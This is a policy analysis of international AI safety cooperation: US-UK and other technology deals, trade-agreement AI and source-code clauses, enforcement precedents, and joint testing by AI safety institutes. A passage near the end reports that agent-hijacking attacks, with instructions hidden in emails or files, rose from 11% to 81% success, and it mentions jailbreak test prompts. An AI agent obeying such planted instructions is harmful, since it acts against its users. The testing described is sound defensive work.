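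Britain and the European Union also committed at their November summit to launching a Digital Partnership. In *What does the EU-UK Summit Joint Statement mean for tech?*, the industry body techUK writes that the partnership "could cover" AI security and safety, among other subjects, and expects it to begin in early 2027. Kyle may therefore get his European partnership while the American one is still partly suspended.

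### Whether AISI and CAISI kept working together

It is unclear whether AISI and CAISI kept working together during the pause. In TRT World's account, neither the American demand nor the British reply mentioned the institutes, and CNA's report of the February restart was about nuclear energy.

The institutes could cooperate without the Technology Prosperity Deal. They had tested OpenAI's o1 together in late 2024, before the deal existed, and their 2024 memorandum did not depend on trade talks. The suspension therefore gave them no formal reason to stop. But officials in either capital could have privately told them to slow down, and any new standards work or staff exchange under the deal may never have begun.

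CAISI signed new testing agreements with developers in May 2026, and AISI tested OpenAI's models later that year. This separate work is not evidence that the two institutes were sharing results. A joint evaluation or a staff secondment dated between December 2025 and February 2026 would settle the question.

### What Britain might give up to revive the deal

British campaigners objected to the deal from the start. Nick Dearden of the campaign group Global Justice Now said in September 2025, "We don't know what we have given away", according to Common Dreams. He worried that American technology companies wanted Britain to drop the digital services tax and some of its regulations. Just Security's *Trading Sovereignty for Scale?* also raised concerns about the deal's effect on British sovereignty. Kirkwood revived the argument in October 2026, asking whether Britain would give up its powers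 to regulate digital companies and what it would gain in return.

The memorandum does not require Britain to repeal anything. The closest it comes is a shared intention to advance "pro-innovation" AI policy, which either government can interpret as it likes. Britain faces pressure because the condition clause ties the technology deal to progress in the trade talks, where American officials treat the tax and the Online Safety Act as obstacles. Britain might therefore have to change one of those laws to revive the deal.

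Starmer defended the deal as a "generational" advance that would bring jobs and investment. Burnham's government held that the tax would give way to "a global solution" once one was in place, according to a Politico report that Kirkwood relayed. The US government argues that the tax discriminates against American companies such as Google and Amazon. The tax applies only to firms with more than £500 million in global revenue and more than £25 million from British users. These thresholds are based on size rather than nationality, but many of the largest firms are American.

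Both laws were still in place in late October 2026, so the critics' fear had not come true. They had good reason to worry, though, because Starmer's government almost cut the tax in return for lower tariffs, and Burnham's was willing to discuss it. Britain could not escape this pressure by giving up the technology deal, because the White House had already threatened tariffs in February 2025 against countries whose taxes or regulations it judged to discriminate against American firms.

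The most important power at stake for AI safety is the power to make companies hand over models, which AISI still lacks. If Parliament granted it, American officials could add the new law to their list of trade barriers. Britain might then have to choose between a legal right to test models and a non-binding promise of cooperation with CAISI. The legal right would probably be worth more, at least for models that companies want to sell in Britain. Britain would still need American help to test models that a company keeps inside an American laboratory.

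### The deals with Japan, South Korea and Sweden

The United States signed similar deals with Japan and South Korea in October 2025 and with Sweden in May 2026. The Japanese and Swedish deals do not include the trade condition in the British deal, and the Korean one reportedly took effect on signature.

Kratsios and Onoda Kimi, Japan's minister for science and technology policy, signed the Japanese deal in Tokyo on 28 October. The full text is in the Cabinet Office of Japan's *Memorandum of Cooperation Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* (2025). The deal took effect once both sides had signed, and its exit clause has the same 180-day default as the British deal's.

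The two governments also agreed to advance and "refocus" the partnership between CAISI and the Japan AI Safety Institute. The work is meant to encourage people to adopt AI, and includes measurement, industry standards and a better understanding of advanced models. The corresponding paragraph in the UK-US deal lists similar work and adds staff exchanges.

The evidence on South Korea's deal is weaker. Hoodline (2025), a local news site, reports that the deal takes effect on the last signature and has no legal force, but its account is short and may omit a condition elsewhere in the text. The White House's *The United States Signs Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and Korea* describes a refocused partnership between CAISI and the Korean institute, and plans to reduce "operational burdens" on technology companies and digital platforms in South Korea. The Korean deal itself covers digital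 rules that Washington dislikes, whereas in the British case Washington raised them through the trade talks.

Sweden's deal, another White House *Memorandum of Understanding Between The Government of the United States of America*, took effect when the last party signed. Either government can leave with 180 days' notice. It has no paragraph on safety institutes and does not authorise the transfer of classified, controlled or proprietary information. Detailed results from tests of an unreleased model would often fall into at least one of those categories, so the governments would need a separate agreement to exchange those results.

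| Deal | When it starts to operate | Exit | Work between safety institutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, September 2025 | Alongside "substantive progress" on the Economic Prosperity Deal | Written notice; 180 days unless the sides agree on another date | Standards, understanding of models, staff exchange |
| Japan, October 2025 | When both sides have signed | Same as the United Kingdom | Standards, understanding of models and their uses |
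| South Korea, October 2025 | Reportedly on the last signature | Reportedly by mutual decision or written notice | Measurement and standards |
| Sweden, May 2026 | On the last signature | 180 days after written notice | None |

The Japanese and Swedish texts show that American negotiators did not insist on a trade condition in every technology deal. It is less clear whether Britain could have refused such a condition, because its leaders wanted to sign during Trump's state visit and the Economic Prosperity Deal was still unfinished.

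Leaving out the condition removes a convenient reason for suspending a deal but does not make the promises binding. Washington could stop cooperating with Japan tomorrow without breaking any legal obligation, though ignoring the agreed notice period might embarrass it slightly more than suspending a deal under a condition clause would.

Deals without a trade condition can still move slowly. South Korea and the United States held the first meeting of their working group in April 2026, more than five months after signing. They spent part of it on the group's structure, according to MLex's *South Korea, US launch working group to implement technology-prosperity deal* (2026). A former American official told the American Institute of Physics (AIP) that new projects might need a full proposal and review on each side, so tangible results could take years. That is very slow for AI testing, because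 developers may release several generations of models in the meantime.

### The EU-US Trade and Technology Council

The EU-US Trade and Technology Council was a regular forum not based on any single signed deal. The European Union and the Biden administration launched it in June 2021. American cabinet members and European commissioners met six times, alternating between the US and Europe, and ten working groups handled the detail.

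The council's AI work focused on vocabulary and measurement. In December 2022 the two sides published a joint roadmap on tools for evaluating AI and managing its risks. Their experts then wrote shared definitions of AI terms, which were useful because the European Union was writing a binding AI law while the United States relied mainly on voluntary commitments. At the last meeting, in Leuven, Belgium, in April 2024, the two sides announced a dialogue between the EU's AI Office and the US AI Safety Institute on scientific questions such as benchmarks and risks.

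No treaty obliged either side to hold another meeting, and the council appears to have lapsed because nobody called one. The American co-chairs left office with President Biden in January 2025, and the Trump administration preferred to negotiate tariffs directly with the EU. It also treated European digital regulation as a trade grievance, which left little support in Washington for a forum meant to bring the two approaches closer.

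Some of the partnership's work can outlast it. Officials can use an agreed definition years after the experts who wrote it have stopped meeting. Regular contact between testing bodies is much more fragile, because someone on each side has to keep arranging it.

### Pax Silica

The Trump administration launched its own, much larger partnership, Pax Silica, in December 2025. The American-led group aims to secure the supply chains behind AI, including minerals, energy and semiconductors. In the founding declaration, reproduced in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, the members cited Trump's call for the United States to lead "a new era of international economic diplomacy".

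Pax Silica started with a handful of countries. By June 2026 its members included Britain, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Germany, India, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). The European Commission joined on behalf of the EU that month, according to its announcement, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026).

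In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean counts 24 countries in Pax Silica, plus the EU and Taiwan. He notes that critics find the group unfocused and centred on the United States, and object to its non-binding form and the absence of Canada and Mexico. Canada's absence matters for AI safety because the country is a Five Eyes member and one of the middle powers Britain hopes to work with. Bean still thinks Pax Silica is better placed than other groups of its kind.

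At the June summit, 35 countries signed a separate statement on AI. In the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, they say they want an approach to AI that promotes "entrepreneurship and innovation". They also committed to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration on regulatory* (2026). The statement is unenforceable, but a country that later wanted compulsory testing of frontier models might have to explain how that was consistent with it.

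On 15 November 2026, ten members signed the San Francisco Declaration: the United States, Britain, Australia, Singapore, Japan, South Korea, India, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Officials expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week, according to Anews.

The full text is in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). In it the governments describe the technologies and infrastructure that they consider essential to AI supply chains, and call protecting them "a shared endeavor". They also resolved to set up working groups, and the State Department listed five proposed subjects:

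- pro-innovation policy frameworks
- adoption of AI in key sectors
- supply chain cooperation
- safe harbours and supply chain security hubs
- AI security and resilience

The Declaration uses the term "super intelligence". Trump had signed an executive order renaming artificial intelligence, according to The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains*. A footnote explains that for some participants the new term simply means AI. This lack of shared terminology is awkward for a group that hopes to agree on technical standards.

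The Declaration contains no commitment to test models, report incidents, share findings on dangerous capabilities or set safety standards. It comes closest in its definition of sensitive technologies, which includes software and knowledge that are essential to AI supply chains and that hostile actors could steal or others could misuse. Model weights might fit that definition, so members could use it as a basis for protecting them. But the governments agreed only on what deserves protection and set no specific tasks or deadlines.

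The proposed group on AI security and resilience could take up such work, for example by agreeing on how companies should guard model weights or by setting up a secure channel for incident warnings. Members would first have to decide that "security" covers the behaviour of AI models as well as the chips, ports and power supplies behind them. Even then, ten governments whose relationships with Washington differ widely would probably share less sensitive information than Britain and the United States could with each other.

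## AI clauses in binding trade and digital economy agreements

A trade agreement binds governments under international law, and usually lets one member take another to arbitration for breaking it. Digital economy agreements are trade agreements about data, software and electronic business, often without tariff cuts. Governments have included articles on AI in both since 2020. The promises in those articles are weak, and another common clause, on software source code, could obstruct compulsory testing of AI models.

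### What governments promise in the AI articles

The verbs in a binding article determine how much it requires. Governments that "recognise" something state a shared view but do not commit to act on it. If they "shall endeavour" to do something, they must make some effort, and a plain "shall" commits them to doing it.

Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA) in 2020. In Article 8.2 of the text published by Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry, they recognise the importance of ethical and governance frameworks for AI. They also "shall endeavour" to promote frameworks that support safe use, and to consider principles such as transparency and fairness. A government could probably meet this obligation by publishing voluntary guidelines.

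Britain and New Zealand went slightly further in an agreement signed in February 2022 and in force since 31 May 2023, according to the UK government's *UK New Zealand Free Trade Agreement* (2023). Its digital chapter, published by the UK government as *Chapter 15* (2022), treats AI as one of several emerging technologies. Each government "shall endeavour" to develop frameworks for using these technologies safely. The two also "shall cooperate, as appropriate", which leaves each side to decide when cooperation is worthwhile. They could, for example, exchange information on laws and enforcement.

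Britain's 2025 agreement with India is weaker. Under Article 12.17 of *Digital Trade* (India's Department of Commerce, 2025), the two governments only "shall endeavour" to cooperate. The article does not mention testing models or sharing the results, although AISI had existed for more than a year and a half by then. The cybersecurity article comes closer to AI safety cooperation, because the governments promise to try to share information and deal swiftly with incidents, which could include an attack by an AI agent.

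| Agreement | Strongest promise on AI | Does dispute settlement apply? |
|---|---|---|
| DEPA, 2020 | "Shall endeavour" to promote governance frameworks | Yes |
| UK-New Zealand, 2022 | "Shall cooperate, as appropriate" | Probably |
| UK-India, 2025 | "Shall endeavour" to develop frameworks and cooperate | Depends on the agreement's separate dispute chapter |

DEPA's members excluded the articles on digital products, cryptography, data transfers and the location of computers from arbitration. They did not exclude the AI article, so one member could bring a complaint against another under it. The dispute mechanism in the British treaty with New Zealand covers every chapter apart from some listed exceptions, according to the UK government's *Draft explanatory memorandum on the Free Trade Agreement*. The digital chapter contains no exclusion of its own.

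A complaint that a government had neglected its AI frameworks would be hard to win. South Korea had promised the European Union "continued and sustained efforts" towards ratifying international labour conventions, and the EU took the country to a panel for moving too slowly. In January 2021 the panel held that the promise was binding, but that South Korea's efforts, though slow, satisfied it. A government could defend slow progress on AI frameworks in the same way.

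DEPA is also poorly suited to sharing test results, however its commitments are worded. Except for open government data, it does not apply to information a government holds, which would include a testing institute's reports. It also does not require members to disclose anything that would harm a company's legitimate commercial interests.

Other agreements follow a similar pattern. Global Issues' *Shaping AI Rules Through Trade Agreements* (2025) counted nine trade agreements with dedicated AI provisions, six of which name no international framework to follow. The other three, including Britain's digital economy agreement with Singapore, refer to AI principles from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, or to the Global Partnership on AI. Khorana and Mahate examined 16 agreements, involving 50 countries, with rules relevant to AI. They sorted the rules into five areas, such as data privacy,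 cross-border data flows and the location of computing, none of which is model safety.

### Source-code clauses and compulsory testing

Many trade agreements stop governments from demanding software companies' source code. The companies wanted this protection because a government that obtained their code could pass it to local competitors. AI developers could use the same protection to resist a law that requires AI testing.

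The US-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), in force since July 2020, contains an influential rule on source code. Article 19.16 bars a member from requiring access to source code, or to an algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition of importing, distributing, selling or using the software. The rule protects only software owned by a person or company from another member.

Canada has its own AI safety institute. If Canada required every frontier model to pass a government test before sale, OpenAI and Anthropic could ask the US government to complain, and the outcome would depend on what Canada's testers needed to see.

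Most tests don't require source code. Testers give the model questions and tasks and examine what it does. The company can switch off the safeguards itself. Canada could make all of this compulsory without breaching Article 19.16.

Testers who want to study a model's inner workings might need its weights, and it is unclear whether source code clauses cover them. Weights do not seem to be source code, because no programmer writes them. A developer could argue that they are part of an algorithm, which the USMCA defines as a sequence of steps for solving a problem or obtaining a result. But the USMCA's Article 19.16 covers an algorithm only as expressed in source code. Britain and India made this limit explicit in a footnote that excludes the algorithm "in any other form", so weights probably fall outside their clause. No trade panel appears to have ruled on the question.

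If Canada demanded the code used to train or run a model, it would have to rely on the exception for regulators. That exception lets a regulatory body or court require a company to hand over source code for a "specific investigation, inspection, examination", enforcement action or court case, with safeguards against disclosure. Testing a particular model before release looks like an examination, but a developer could argue that routine access to every company's code, without any suspicion of wrongdoing, is not "specific". The tester must also be a regulatory body, so an institute that only tests and advises, as AISI does in Britain, might not qualify.

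Britain and Singapore wrote a broader exception in Article 8.61-K of the UK government's *UK Singapore Digital Economy Agreement* (2023). It omits the word "specific" and includes designated conformity assessment bodies, which check products against standards. It also covers monitoring whether companies comply with codes of conduct and other standards. This would suit compulsory pre-deployment testing well, provided the government formally designated its institute.

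The UK-India exception also covers conformity assessment bodies, and a footnote extends it to certain requirements meant to promote algorithmic accountability. But the agreement's basic ban is wider than the USMCA's, since it applies even when access to the code is not a condition of sale. A government that obtains code must also allow access only to people essential to the task. Britain therefore probably could not pass an Indian company's code to CAISI, although it could still share its own conclusions about how the model behaved.

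None of these clauses protects American developers in Britain, because Britain has no such agreement with the United States. That could change if the digital trade talks planned under the Economic Prosperity Deal produced a binding text. However, in October 2023 the Biden administration stopped backing source-code rules in talks at the World Trade Organization (WTO), saying that Congress needed room to regulate technology companies. The European Union has continued to adopt them. Its digital trade agreement with Singapore bans forced transfers of source code (The Brussels Times, *EU-Singapore digital trade pact aims to curb data localisation demands*, 2026) and took effect on 1 February 2026 (European Commission, *EU–Singapore Digital Trade Agreement enters into force*, 2026).

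### Exceptions for safety and security

A testing law that broke a source-code clause might still be lawful under an agreement's general exceptions. DEPA incorporates the general exceptions from the WTO's agreement on services, and the USMCA applies several of them to digital trade. These exceptions allow measures necessary to protect human life or health, or to enforce laws on safety.

Trade law interprets "necessary" strictly. A government could struggle to show that it needed a model's training code if ordinary tests of the model's behaviour would reveal the same dangers. It also could not use the exception as a disguised trade barrier, for example by testing only foreign models that compete with a local one.

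The security exception is far looser. DEPA and the USMCA both let a government take measures "that it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. In 2019 a WTO panel decided it could review a government's use of an older security exception, which lists the circumstances in which it applies. The newer texts have no such list, so a panel would have less to review. Canada could probably defend a broad testing law by pointing to AI-assisted cyberattacks.

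The same exception also lets a government refuse to share what it finds. DEPA and the USMCA do not require a member to provide information if it decides that disclosure would harm its essential security interests. Britain's agreement with New Zealand also has national security exceptions, according to the UK government's *UK-New Zealand FTA Chapter 32* (2022). A detailed account of how a model broke into a network is the sort of information a government would withhold on these grounds. Unless negotiators narrowed the exception, governments could withhold the most dangerous findings even under a binding duty to share them.

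### What labour clauses show about enforcement

Trade agreements have a reputation for enforcement because a member that loses a case may face higher tariffs. Hafner-Burton's work on human rights clauses suggests that trade penalties can modestly affect other policies. It does not show how a formal complaint would fare, but labour clauses give a better idea of that.

The United States brought the first labour case to reach a panel under a trade agreement. American and Guatemalan unions complained in April 2008 that Guatemala was not enforcing its labour laws, in breach of its trade agreement with the United States and other countries in the region. The two governments held consultations and agreed an enforcement plan, but the plan did not settle the dispute. The panel issued its final report in June 2017, more than nine years after the unions' complaint.

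The United States had to prove that Guatemala had failed to enforce its laws, that it had done so through "a sustained or recurring course of action or inaction", and that this had affected trade between the members. It proved much of the first point by showing that, at eight workplaces and in cases involving 74 workers, Guatemala had not made employers obey court orders, such as orders to rehire illegally dismissed workers.

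The complaint failed because the panel interpreted the trade requirement to mean that an exporting employer must have gained some competitive advantage, and it found enough evidence of this at only one employer. One case could not amount to a sustained or recurring course of action or inaction. Guatemala therefore won, even though the panel agreed that it had failed to protect workers.

An AI safety complaint would face the same difficulty if negotiators copied this wording. If a government withheld a warning that a model could help make a weapon, that might be a grave breach of trust, but it would be hard to show that it had given any company a trade advantage. One serious incident would also not be a recurring course of conduct.

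Having learned from the case, the USMCA's negotiators required panels in labour disputes to presume that a violation affected trade unless the accused government proves otherwise. They also created the rapid response mechanism, which deals with individual workplaces where employers deny workers the right to organise and bargain collectively.

The mechanism starts with a petition, usually from a union, to a committee of American officials, who have 30 days to decide whether the evidence is credible. If it is, the United States asks Mexico to review the case. Mexico has 10 days to say whether it will conduct the review and 45 days to complete it. In the meantime, the United States can delay final settlement of customs duties on goods from the factory involved. If the governments cannot agree on a remedy, a panel can examine the case. The factory may then lose its tariff benefits or pay penalties,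 and the United States can refuse entry to goods from repeat offenders.

By early 2025 the United States had used the mechanism more than 30 times, and most cases had ended without a panel. One of the earliest concerned a General Motors plant in Silao, Mexico. The United States asked for a review in May 2021, after complaints about a vote on the workers' union contract. The workers rejected the contract in a new vote that August and chose an independent union the following February. The mechanism has limits, though, and in 2024 its first panel decided that it had no jurisdiction over a mining dispute that began years before the USMCA.

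The cases show that a trade agreement can produce results in months when the complaint concerns one workplace and the penalty falls on that workplace's exports, though their number does not prove that Mexican workers in general are better off.

### What an enforceable safety clause would need

A clause modelled on the one in the Guatemala case would require each government to enforce its own AI testing laws. That would achieve little between Britain and the United States, because AISI and CAISI both depend on voluntary access. The rapid response mechanism could rely on domestic law because Mexico had rewritten its labour law in 2019 to meet the USMCA's requirements. Negotiators of an AI clause would likewise have to make new legislation part of the agreement. For example, each government could promise that it "shall require" developers in its territory to give the other's testing body access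 to a covered model at least 30 days before release. Arbitrators could easily check compliance.

The clause would also need its own timetable, because ordinary arbitration is too slow. Under DEPA, consultations last 60 days, and appointing arbitrators takes about a month. The arbitrators then have 150 days for an initial report and another 30 for the final one, which brings the total to about nine months. The loser normally has up to 15 months to comply. The winner could therefore wait two years before it may suspend any benefits, and by then the developer would probably have replaced the model.

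Even then, the winner may suspend only benefits equivalent in effect to the breach. Arbitrators can estimate the cost of an illegal tariff from trade figures, but there is no agreed way to price a missed safety test. The other government could avoid that calculation if it penalised the model itself. If a developer released a model without giving the promised access, that government could suspend the model's sale until the tests were complete. This would not help with models used only inside a company's own laboratory or models whose weights anyone could already download.

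Complaints would have to concern a single model, with no need to prove a pattern or an effect on trade. Arbitrators would need security clearances and a way to examine confidential test results. The two governments would also have to agree in advance when either could still invoke the security exception, which might be the hardest part to negotiate.

The labour mechanism also depends on American leverage. The United States buys around 80% of Mexico's exports, so a Mexican factory owner can hardly do without that market. An American AI company could withstand losing the Canadian market, and withdrawing a model from Canada might hurt Canadian businesses more than the developer. The European Union could threaten to cut off market access more credibly because its market is much larger.

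The mechanism also treats the two countries differently. Mexico can complain about an American workplace only if that workplace is already under an enforced order from the US labour relations board. American negotiators might well want similar protection for AI companies in the United States.

### Exit and the USMCA review of 2026

A member can leave DEPA or the USMCA with six months' notice, about the same as the 180-day default in the Technology Prosperity Deal, so making an agreement binding does not by itself give partners much more warning. The main difference is that DEPA and the USMCA have no condition clause that lets a government pause them when trade talks go badly.

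The USMCA also has a 16-year term, with a review after the first six years. If all three leaders confirm that they want to continue, the term restarts for another 16 years. If any of them refuses, the members review the agreement every year until all three agree to extend it or it expires.

At the USMCA's first review, on 1 July 2026, Canada and Mexico agreed to extend the agreement but the United States did not, according to Brookings' *USMCA review reviewed*. The agreement will expire on 1 July 2036 unless all three governments confirm an extension in writing, which they can do at any time, according to White & Case's *USMCA 2026 Joint Review* (2026). The United States wanted changes that would restore manufacturing jobs and reduce its trade deficits, according to Insurance Journal's *US Declines to Extend North American Trade Deal* (2026).

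The result for an AI clause would have been mixed. The United States stopped its technology deal with Britain as soon as it lost patience with their trade talks. It was also dissatisfied with the USMCA, but that agreement "remains in force", according to the US trade representative, quoted in Thompson Hine's *USTR Issues Statement on Status of USMCA Review* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *USMCA Joint Review Triggers Annual Reviews* (2026) reports that tariff preferences and dispute settlement continued. A duty in the USMCA to test AI models would have continued too, even though the dispute was about factories and deficits.

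But that duty would now come up for bargaining every year. An American official said that President Trump would seek separate deals with Canada and Mexico lasting up to ten years, according to Fox Business' *US decides not to renew USMCA trade pact* (2026). If those deals replaced the USMCA, negotiators would have to include the AI clause in both to keep it. An agreement can also stay in force while its benefits shrink. In 2025 the United States stayed in the USMCA but put new tariffs on some Canadian and Mexican goods, citing emergency powers and national security.

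### Meltzer's proposal and the problem of slow amendment

*Toward international cooperation on foundational AI models* (Meltzer, 2023) is an early argument for giving trade agreements a larger role in AI governance. Governments were already discussing AI principles and standards in bodies such as the G7 and the OECD. Meltzer argued that trade agreements could turn the results of those discussions into commitments and help governments deal with the effects of one country's AI rules on another. He wrote for the Brookings Institution, which acknowledged financial support from IBM and google.org.

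He proposed that governments put the G7's code of conduct for AI developers and NIST's AI risk management framework into trade agreements. He also wanted them to work towards recognising one another's AI audits, which could save companies from repeating the same test in several countries. His list of new commitments does not include pre-deployment testing by governments or exchanging findings on dangerous capabilities.

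Two of his ideas come from WTO rules on product standards and food safety. Governments would base their AI rules on international standards and on a risk assessment. This could prevent arbitrary regulation, but it constrains governments rather than the companies that build models. It can also work against precaution. The European Union banned beef from cattle treated with growth hormones, and in 1998 the WTO's appeal judges ruled that the ban was not based on a proper risk assessment. The United States and Canada then raised tariffs on European goods, but the European Union kept its ban. A government that held back an AI model because nobody yet understood its risks could face a similar complaint.

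Governments have taken up little of this so far. In their 2025 agreement, Britain and India promised only to try to develop frameworks, taking international principles into account. They did not commit to Meltzer's code of conduct or to basing their AI rules on a risk assessment.

Trade agreements are slow to amend, which is a serious objection to using them for AI. The CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement that Britain joined in 2024, took its digital chapter from a text that negotiators finished in 2015. Ciuriak (2025), in *Updating the CPTPP Digital Economy Measures*, says the chapter was cutting-edge when it began, but that AI has since made major advances and trade has changed dramatically. Members were still discussing how to update the chapter a decade after negotiators finished the text.

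Changing DEPA requires every member to agree and to approve the change under its domestic procedures. Britain and New Zealand scheduled a review of their digital chapter within two years of its taking effect, while Britain and India allowed five years. References to outside bodies can also go out of date. The UK-New Zealand article mentions the Global Partnership on AI, which merged its work with the OECD's in 2024.

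Governments can avoid some of this by keeping technical details out of the treaty. DEPA lets its members set out detailed cooperation in separate memoranda, and commits them to providing appropriate resources within their capacities. Governments could put a lasting duty to cooperate on testing in the treaty and list the models, tests and deadlines in a memorandum that officials can revise quickly. That memorandum would be no more binding than any other, so a government could honour the duty in general terms while letting the tests lapse.

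## Standalone agreements between safety institutes and between governments

A standalone agreement covers only AI, or only AI safety, and does not need another deal to operate. Allied governments have done most of their known joint testing under such agreements. Nearly all are short, non-binding texts between testing institutes or ministries. Governments have also negotiated one binding treaty on AI, through the Council of Europe, but it leaves out national security.

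### The British and American institutes

Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, and Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, signed a memorandum on AI safety on 1 April 2024, according to the UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024). Their governments had announced the two countries' safety institutes five months earlier.

The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) states that the institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluating models, do technical research together, explore staff exchanges and share information across all their activities. They also intended to carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. The joint test was the only item that anyone could later mark as done or not done. It was also the easiest to deliver, because the institutes did not need a developer's permission to test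 a model that was already public.

The institutes promised to share information only "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts". Developers give the institutes unreleased models under agreements that may forbid passing anything on, so a company could prevent the British institute from telling the American one what it had found. The British AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* also lists sharing access to models, which the government's summary does not mention. The institutes could hardly have shared access without the developers' consent.

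The summary contains no budget, end date or notice period. Each institute had to pay for its own work, and either government could stop at any time.

The institutes nevertheless did more than they had promised. In November 2024 they published a joint evaluation of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they had tested before its release. They examined its abilities in biology, cyberattacks and software development, and how well its safeguards held up. A month later they published their evaluation of OpenAI's o1, which solved 45% of 40 public cybersecurity challenges. The best of the models the American institute used for comparison solved 35%.

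A second team of testers can help show that an AI agent is much less safe than a public test suggests. This happened in work on agent hijacking, where an attacker hides instructions in an email or file that an agent will read, hoping it will obey them. The American institute first tried the strongest attack in an existing public test, which succeeded 11% of the time. With help from the British institute, testers then wrote new attacks aimed at the particular model, and the best of these succeeded 81% of the time.

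### The arrangements with Canada and Australia

Britain and Canada announced their partnership on 20 May 2024. Donelan agreed it with François-Philippe Champagne, then Canada's science minister. Canada's institute did not open until that November, so the governments left many details for later and said they would work towards a memorandum of understanding.

The UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* (2024) included an unusually concrete promise that AISI would let the Canadian institute share its priority access to part of Britain's public supercomputing capacity for joint research. AISI controlled this allocation and could share it without asking a company or the Treasury. The governments also said they would make arrangements for secondments, and that both institutes intended to work with the Americans on "systemic" AI safety, which means protecting the wider systems,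 such as public services, in which people use AI.

In July 2025 AISI launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on making AI systems reliably do what their developers intend. Its backers included the Canadian institute, charities and companies. In December 2025 the British and Canadian governments said that their institutes would continue to collaborate, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom strengthen ties on quantum and digital infrastructure* (2025).

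They renewed the partnership on 13 October 2026, when Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, visited London. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) sets out three areas of work:

- They will develop compatible standards for AI security and identify where common international standards should come next.
- They will improve information sharing, using Five Eyes channels for sensitive reports, and exchange lessons on making their societies more resilient.
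- They will hold regular exchanges on what frontier models can do, new risks and methods of evaluation.

The renewal is stronger than the 2024 text on sensitive information but weaker on practical help. In 2024 the governments said they would arrange secondments, but in 2026 they spoke only of "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. The 2026 text does not mention shared computing or the planned memorandum. Officials may have already arranged some of this and seen no need to repeat it. But after two years, a reader would expect figures for secondments or joint tests, and the governments gave none.

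Australia's arrangement with Britain resembles the early form of Canada's. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, and Andrew Charlton, Australia's assistant minister for technology, signed a memorandum in Canberra on 25 May 2026. Australia was still setting up its institute, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). The two countries aim to share information on new capabilities and ways of testing them, do joint research and support the international network of institutes. The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* says the agreement also "opens the door" to staff exchanges. Neither government mentioned access to unreleased models.

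| Arrangement | Who agreed it | State of the partner's institute | Most concrete promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK-US, April 2024 | Donelan and Raimondo | Announced five months earlier | At least one joint test of a public model |
| UK-Canada, May 2024 | Donelan and Champagne | Not yet open | Use of AISI's computing allocation for joint research |
| UK-Australia, May 2026 | Narayan and Charlton | Still being set up | Exchange of information on capabilities and testing |
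| UK-Canada renewal, October 2026 | The two governments, during Solomon's visit | Open for almost two years | Regular exchanges on capabilities, risks and methods |

The governments published no funding figure and no withdrawal procedure for any of these four arrangements. The missing funding figure matters more, because a new institute with a small staff will probably send people abroad only if someone pays for their replacements.

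Governments keep making more of these agreements. Australia and Canada have a memorandum that covers joint research and the exchange of methods and tools, according to the Australian Government. On 12 November 2026 Narayan met Norway's digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, and the two committed to "explore" cooperation between AISI and AI Norway, involving both countries' cybersecurity agencies. That commitment is one of six in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, which also covers computing infrastructure and military uses of AI. AISI is at the centre of most of this activity. Its partners gain a good deal from its experience, but a partner that is still recruiting seems to offer AISI little beyond goodwill and perhaps support in negotiations over standards.

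### How the network of institutes works

The *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024) laid the basis for a wider network. Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States signed it at the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco that November, with the United States as its first chair. Kenya had joined by then, while Germany and Italy took part only through the European Union.

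The network has no founding treaty and cannot instruct its members. One or two institutes propose a project and lead it, and the others decide whether to contribute staff. At the first meeting, governments and foundations pledged more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content, but each donor kept control of its own money. This loose structure means that joining requires little commitment and that a member can lose interest without resigning.

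In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. Britain and the United States had already dropped "safety" from their own institutes' names. The new title describes technical work that the Trump administration could support, and this may well have helped keep the United States in the network.

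The network's members have run three joint testing exercises. In November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot on Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They tested its general academic knowledge, its performance in several languages and its tendency to make things up when answering from a supplied document. Small differences in method changed the results. Hosting companies' optimisations, which make a model faster or cheaper to run, also changed them, so two institutes could get different scores from what they believed was the same model.

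Singapore led a larger exercise in 2025 to test models in different languages. Institutes from nine members tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including English, French, Mandarin, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Another AI model judged the answers, and people then checked its judgements. Both the safeguards and the automated judge were more reliable in some languages than in others. An institute that tested only in English, or relied on an automated judge in every language, could therefore miss weaknesses in a model's safeguards.

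The members turned to testing AI agents in July 2025. Singapore led tests of whether agents would leak sensitive information or help with fraud, and Britain led tests on cyberattacks. Agents are harder to test than chatbots because they take many steps and use other software. If an agent fails to complete a fraud, it may have refused or used the software wrongly, and testers can tell which only from a record of its steps. The institutes concentrated on problems like this and treated the models' scores as secondary.

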